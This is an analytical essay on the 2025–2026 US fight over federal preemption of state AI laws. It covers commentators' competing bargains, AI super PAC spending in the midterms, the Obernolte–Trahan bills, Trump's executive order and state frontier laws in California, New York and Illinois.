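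The two statements are consistent if he meant the power to block. Safety groups belonged to a coalition that could stop preemption, and they would lose the benefit of that power if they left. But they could not trade away the coalition's veto, because they could only promise to withdraw their own objections. Steve Bannon, the unions and the Republican governors would have kept objecting. This problem affects Leicht's deal as much as Hashim's counter-offer, because both relied on safety groups having something to trade.

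Leicht returned to the question in November, in *The Night Before Preemption*. He accepted that delay hurt the industry, since AI was unpopular and an election was coming, but denied that it made safety groups any stronger. Delay would stop the industry from getting what it wanted, but he saw "no clear model" for turning general hostility to AI into laws on frontier risks. He was more precise on this point than Hashim. Ball's essay did not discuss which side was stronger, though he wrote that he had become more doubtful about preemption's political prospects since leaving government.

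### What the super PACs bought

In Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, also from October 2025, Hashim had proposed two congressional campaigns as a test of whether tech money could crush candidates who championed AI safety or whether such candidates could attract valuable support. The candidates were Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had led the work on the RAISE Act. Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign.

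Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Public First, a rival network of super PACs whose main known backer was Anthropic, entered the elections on the safety side. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, a protégé of the retiring congressman. Wiener finished first in his primary that month and advanced to a November run-off.

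Bores's defeat is the best evidence for Leicht's warning. Bores wrote a moderate frontier law, the industry spent millions against him, and he lost. But it is hard to say that the money decided the race, because both sides spent heavily and Lasher was a strong local candidate. A super PAC that wants to frighten Congress needs defeats that nobody can explain another way. Before the vote, Leicht himself thought Leading the Future was failing to repeat Fairshake's success. He wrote in *Failing the Future* that Bores "might well lose", but that the attacks had raised his profile and brought him donations.

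Leading the Future's victories were less impressive than they looked. In March one of its affiliates spent about $1.26 million on two Trump-endorsed Texas Republicans, who won their primaries outright. Veronica Irwin pointed out in Transformer that those races had never been close, and that Public First was putting its money into tighter ones. Leading the Future also backed Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, although he had publicly disagreed with Trump about preempting state AI laws.

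By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million, according to the same Intercept analysis. Contested general election races had received 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending. These figures may understate total spending, because the network had also moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware.

The general election went badly for the industry. The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost too, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. In those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on losing sides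 and $28.3 million on winning ones. These figures combine the two industries, however, and if AI groups put so little into contested races, most of that money must have come from crypto.

Hashim was therefore right that the industry could not easily buy Congress, and the losses of crypto money also support his doubts about Fairshake. The elections cannot show how many politicians quietly avoided AI safety groups because of what happened to Bores. At least some did not, since members of both parties put their names to a frontier safety bill a month after he lost.

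### A deal on paper

That bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft was close to what Hashim had asked for, though it required a larger concession. It gave CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year. It required frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In return, it barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

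| Proposal | Federal rules | What states would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, October 2025 | Disclosure of safety practices and model specifications | New laws aimed at developers on four subjects, for three years |
| Leicht, October 2025 | Disclosure plus light testing or regulation of companies | Frontier laws and some others |
| Hashim, October 2025 | Disclosure, a legal basis for CAISI, perhaps testing | Laws on those same issues |
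| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports, outside audits, a legal basis for CAISI | All laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports, outside audits, power to suspend dangerous models | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called the draft "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". He objected to its preemption, which might override some child-safety laws and would stop states from strengthening their frontier laws. He did not say whether safety groups should accept the trade. He gave Leicht's argument for it, that the federal government urgently needed to start building the capacity to regulate AI, and conceded that waiting for a Democratic Congress could have very bad consequences. He also wrote that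 safety advocates were "not the ones who will decide" what happened to the bill, which suggests they were not in a position of strength.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI gave the fullest criticism, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He too judged the draft's federal half the best yet proposed. State governments lack the staff and powers to run a serious audit system. Illinois had passed an audit law, but companies would choose and pay their own auditors, and he expected them to favour lenient ones. A federal agency could license auditors and write rules against conflicts of interest. But he thought the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would preempt state laws.

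Bullock's legal argument depended on the words "specifically regulating". Courts that interpret similar phrases often look at what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one, and might override child-safety laws such as Idaho's. He was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grew.

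*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, accused Hashim of leaving out the word "model". The federal draft defined a model as a set of learned numerical values, and it expressly preserved state laws on products built from models. Most state AI laws concern such products. Idaho's law, for example, puts its duties on whoever offers the chatbot, who can comply by using filters, warnings and parental controls. It also limits the liability of the model's developer. Texas's law does not allow civil penalties for a system that has not been deployed.

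The reply is convincing about Texas and Idaho, and it shows that Bullock overstated how many existing laws were at risk. But it does not answer his point about future laws. Its author agreed that the draft would override state frontier laws, the laws safety groups most wanted states to improve.

Obernolte and Trahan then removed much of the dispute by introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which would preempt only state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill, covered in an unsigned item in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Hashim had thought a narrower version was unlikely because senior Republicans already found the draft too narrow. The bill introduced seven weeks later was much like the counter-offer he had made the previous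 October. Safety specialists mostly liked it, although no major group had endorsed it and several complained that state laws would lapse before the federal rules were ready.

### Who was right about waiting?

The terms offered to safety groups improved, although Leicht had warned that they would get worse if the groups waited. Ball had offered disclosure in exchange for a ban on state laws covering four subjects, whereas the FRONTIER Act offered audits and emergency powers in exchange for a ban limited to the subjects the bill itself covered. The coalition deserves only part of the credit. Bullock says the debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trahan gave this as her reason for working on the bill. Leicht had doubted that such warnings would be enough to get frontier safety laws passed. They did at least bring the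 subject back to Congress, though Hashim's reply had not relied on them.

The coalition also helped block the June draft. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "disastrous". Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, also opposed it. Jung's (2026) *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* reported that a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as the basis for "productive dialogue". The commission's co-chair, Valerie Foushee, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Three months earlier, the Public First network had spent $1.62 million to help her win a close primary. The network had therefore helped elect an opponent of the most ambitious safety bill yet written, which supports Leicht's doubts about what allies would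 do for frontier safety.

Those allies could also be offered their own deal. In June the White House sounded out support for a package of rules on children's online safety and digital likenesses in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, according to Loesel (2026), an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute who opposed the idea. The reported offer did not include frontier safety. Hashim had warned safety groups against betraying their partners, who had at least as much opportunity to betray them. In July Trump reportedly held back from endorsing a package by Marsha Blackburn because Ted Cruz doubted it could pass Congress.

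That doubt applied to every version of the bargain, and Hashim's forecast has held up best on this point. The June draft was too broad for Democrats and too narrow for senior Republicans, as he had predicted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Unless the outgoing Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The new majority may want stronger rules and less preemption, but it will still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

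## Did the repeated attempts at preemption backfire on the AI industry?

Hashim predicted that no broad version of preemption could get 60 votes in the Senate, and this was first tested within a month. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that he was considering putting preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

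### The defence bill

President Trump endorsed the idea the next day, calling for a "Federal Standard" that "protects children AND prevents censorship!" In Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*, Hashim relayed a report that a few hours earlier Trump had met Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the lobbying arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. Only the timing links the meeting to the endorsement. Trump had reportedly backed the Blackburn-Cruz compromise in June, so he may have needed little persuading.

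Hashim thought supporters were in a stronger position than in the summer because Trump was pushing much harder and the super PAC's money might change some votes, but he still rated their chances as poor. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, opposed the plan, as did Senate Democrats and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis, Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Spencer Cox of Utah.

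He was right. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that he added, "we're still looking at other places". The next day Hashim wrote that Scalise had "conceded defeat" and quoted only the first remark.

### An order instead of a law

The White House's fallback was an executive order against state AI laws. The Information, Reuters and Semafor had already reported on a draft when Hashim published the full text in Transformer on 19 November. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately used the draft as a threat to make Congress act. House Republican leaders reportedly asked the White House to hold the order back while they negotiated.

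An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot override state law by itself. Under the draft, the attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list objectionable laws and withhold part of those states' BEAD broadband money, while other agencies would look for other grants to withhold. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state rules that require models to alter "truthful outputs".

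The task force's first listed argument was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. Hashim pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument in a September paper, and Hendrix (2025) credited him with the observation in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. The resemblance does not prove that the firm contributed to the draft, since several other commentators had raised the idea.

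Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, thought the argument had no merit against the laws the draft criticised. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, and held that state laws are generally safe from this kind of challenge unless they deliberately favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. Supporters of preemption prefer a 1970 case in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule that would have required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under that precedent, a law can also fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that bills such as New York's RAISE Act would do little for safety. Bullock answered that this was a policy judgement, which courts usually leave to legislatures.

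He also considered the other legal routes weak. The FCC has some power to override state rules on telecommunications and information services, but under legal precedent AI is neither. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, had called an attempt to use that power "a Quixotic exercise in futility". An FTC policy statement generally cannot override state law on its own.

Bullock took the funding threats more seriously. They put at risk the BEAD money that states had planned to spend on something other than building networks, an estimated $21 billion or more. The draft order threatened any state that had a disfavoured law, whereas the final versions of the moratorium had threatened only states that accepted new money. Bullock could not say whether this was legal. A federal court had just ruled against the Transportation Department for making its grants conditional on help with immigration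 enforcement. But he thought that a long delay in payment could be enough to deter a state, and that conservative states would be more likely to give way than California or New York.

Trump signed the order on 11 December. It kept the draft's task force and its threat to BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The draft had criticised California's frontier law, SB 53, and Colorado's AI Act, but the signed order singled out only Colorado's, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. The order also exempted child-safety measures, according to *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. That exemption addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium.

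### Hashim's case that the industry was losing

Between Scalise's retreat and the signing, Hashim published *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* in Transformer. He argued that the industry had come out of the two attempts weaker.

Scalise and Ted Cruz had twice asked for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Hashim wrote that this had united child-safety groups, Steve Bannon's wing of the right, AI safety groups and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders in opposition. Next time, he argued, the industry would have to "concede far more ground". Leamer had already endorsed a framework that would have looked too expansive six months earlier. Delay also hurt the industry, because AI was becoming less popular and politicians would grow more reluctant to give companies "a free pass". The industry had used up political capital too. Trump looked weak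 after endorsing a plan that failed, and Hashim expected him to be "wary of taking advice from the likes of Leamer".

Hashim wrote that "almost everyone agrees" that federal regulation of AI is preferable to state regulation, and he was not arguing for fifty sets of rules. But he called preemption with no meaningful federal substitute "dead in the water".

Hashim's prediction about Trump soon looked doubtful. Eight days later, Trump signed an order that gave the industry much of what its lobbyists wanted, even if they would have preferred a statute. In May 2026 he pulled another order, on government review of new models, at the last minute. His advisers were divided over it. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House adviser on AI, favoured little or no regulation.

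Hashim's explanation for the united opposition is better but incomplete. The lack of a federal standard did bring these groups together in 2025. But when the Great American AI Act included a serious standard in June 2026, consumer groups and many House Democrats still fought it, because losing state laws was enough reason for them to object.

### A better offer, but to whom?

The White House's own legislative framework, a four-page outline published on 20 March 2026, offered more than the 2025 texts. If minors were likely to use an AI service, Congress would require it to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also consider protecting people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. States could keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could still decide where data centres went and how their own agencies used AI.

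The framework offered almost nothing on frontier AI. Federal agencies would learn enough about the most capable models to plan for national security problems, but developers would have no duty to disclose anything and Congress would create no new regulator. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". In his newsletter essay *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed some of the proposals, especially those on free speech, but called the framework "largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act". He assumed that the passage on creators was included to keep Marsha Blackburn's support.

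So supporters had conceded more, as Hashim predicted, but mostly to the people whose objections had defeated the moratorium. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that Cruz was taking a similar approach and had said that month that a package on AI and children's safety could come within six weeks.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures kept passing frontier AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate's 99-1 vote. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, release information about each new model, and report critical safety incidents. These requirements are deliberately light, and Bullock noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies by publishing a bare outline.

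New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, while the moratorium was still before Congress. On 11 December, the day Trump signed his order, Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with wording from California's SB 53. According to Bullock, the final law's transparency rules are substantially identical to California's, though the law also gives a state agency some power to write further rules.

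This counts against Hashim's claim from the week before that the position of groups wanting to regulate AI had "never been stronger". A Democratic governor had weakened one of their main bills while the coalition was winning in Washington. Companies also got matching rules in two large states without help from Congress.

Illinois went further in May 2026. Its SB 315 has the same transparency requirements and adds third-party audits to check that companies follow their own safety policies. The original RAISE Act had included audits until industry opposition got them removed. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and two days later Hashim signed the lead essay in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. He argued that each stronger state law increased what a federal deal would have to include, because safety groups would not trade that law for something weaker.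 He thought Jay Obernolte's offer of mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium was now untenable and that audits were "the new table stakes for any federal deal."

Six days later Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, which included audits. The prediction was correct, but Illinois can hardly have been the main cause, since Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months. The idea was also already spreading, as the Connecticut legislature had just approved a voluntary pilot for outside bodies to assess AI systems.

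The influence of the earlier state laws is easier to establish. They set the minimum that a federal bill would have to match. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions were copied almost word for word from SB 53. When the bill returned in July as the FRONTIER Act, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill was meant to preempt.

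For the preemption campaign to have backfired, the industry must have lost something it could otherwise have had. California and New York would probably have passed their AI laws even if nobody had proposed a moratorium, so those laws are a cost of failing to get preemption rather than of trying to get it. SB 53 came from the senator who had written SB 1047, and New York's bill was well advanced before the Senate voted.

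Hashim thought the repeated attempts had backfired. He wrote that wise opponents of regulation would have recognized a year earlier what "may have been the best deal they were ever going to get." This is hard to reconcile with his view in October 2025 that only a narrow trade could pass, since such a trade would have left in force most of the state laws that companies disliked. The industry may have missed a chance at a less demanding federal law, but that law probably wouldn't have resolved its main complaint.

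The industry was also divided by this point. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, while a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Build American AI expressed support only after the bill had passed. A month before endorsing SB 315, OpenAI had supported a different Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency rules, but it disavowed the shield after an outcry. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Hashim welcomed the change and left open whether the company had come to appreciate the stakes or its public affairs chief was "simply reading the room".

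### Where federal pressure worked

The order had more effect in Republican states. On 24 March 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told a committee that his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots was "dear to my heart". Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models but kept those on chatbots. In Missouri, a broad bill on AI liability met resistance because the state stood to lose $900 million in broadband funding. MultiState found that frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Florida also stalled or changed after federal pressure.

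Bullock had expected the funding threat to work this way, whether or not it was legal. Hashim did not account for this in his December argument because he was writing about Congress, where the coalition could block a bill, but the White House could pressure states one at a time. The results also showed the same split as the federal offers, with bills to protect children from chatbots still advancing while bills on catastrophic risk stalled.

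The administration has achieved less in court. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the first time the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the act violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would push developers to discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal results, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). This argument is quite different from the one about interstate commerce.

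Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. The ruling became unnecessary on 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

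The lawsuit may have sped up Colorado's rewrite of the act, but the rewrite had local causes. Polis had disliked the act since he signed it, and a task force he convened began work on a new version during a special session in 2025. Brianna Titone, a state legislator, told Government Technology that because of this work the lawsuit "really doesn't have any relevance". She had an interest in denying that federal pressure forced the change, but the work did begin before the lawsuit.

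The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July, arguing that federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling against a state AI law. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department has since created a second AI task force, but that one deals with criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI.

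### The effect of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities changed the debate in Washington. More than 30 members of Congress from both parties signed a letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. Cruz acknowledged a need "to protect against catastrophic risk", though he warned against stifling innovation. The White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test what new models could do in a cyberattack. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a model of the same class, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public.

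The White House wrote its March framework after both defeats but before Mythos. The framework included concessions on children and creators but no duties for frontier developers. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, which came after Mythos, did impose such duties. The defeats therefore deserve much of the credit for the child-safety terms, and Mythos deserves much of the credit for the willingness to regulate frontier AI.

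The division is not perfect. Obernolte had been looking for a Democratic partner for months, and he would not have needed one if the 2025 attempts had succeeded. Illinois legislators had introduced the first version of SB 315 in February. But Trahan said she joined Obernolte because of Mythos, and Hashim's December argument did not depend on such a shock.

### Preemption in December 2026

Congress still has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees in July. Its terms differ greatly from the moratorium's. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

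The midterm elections have given Hashim's point about delay its strongest support. The July version of Trahan's bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, she published a version with what she called "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. It would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. The election result had many causes besides AI, and a Republican president would still have to sign the bill. But if Trahan's new terms became law, AI companies would have to follow the federal law and could still face stricter rules in any state that passed them.
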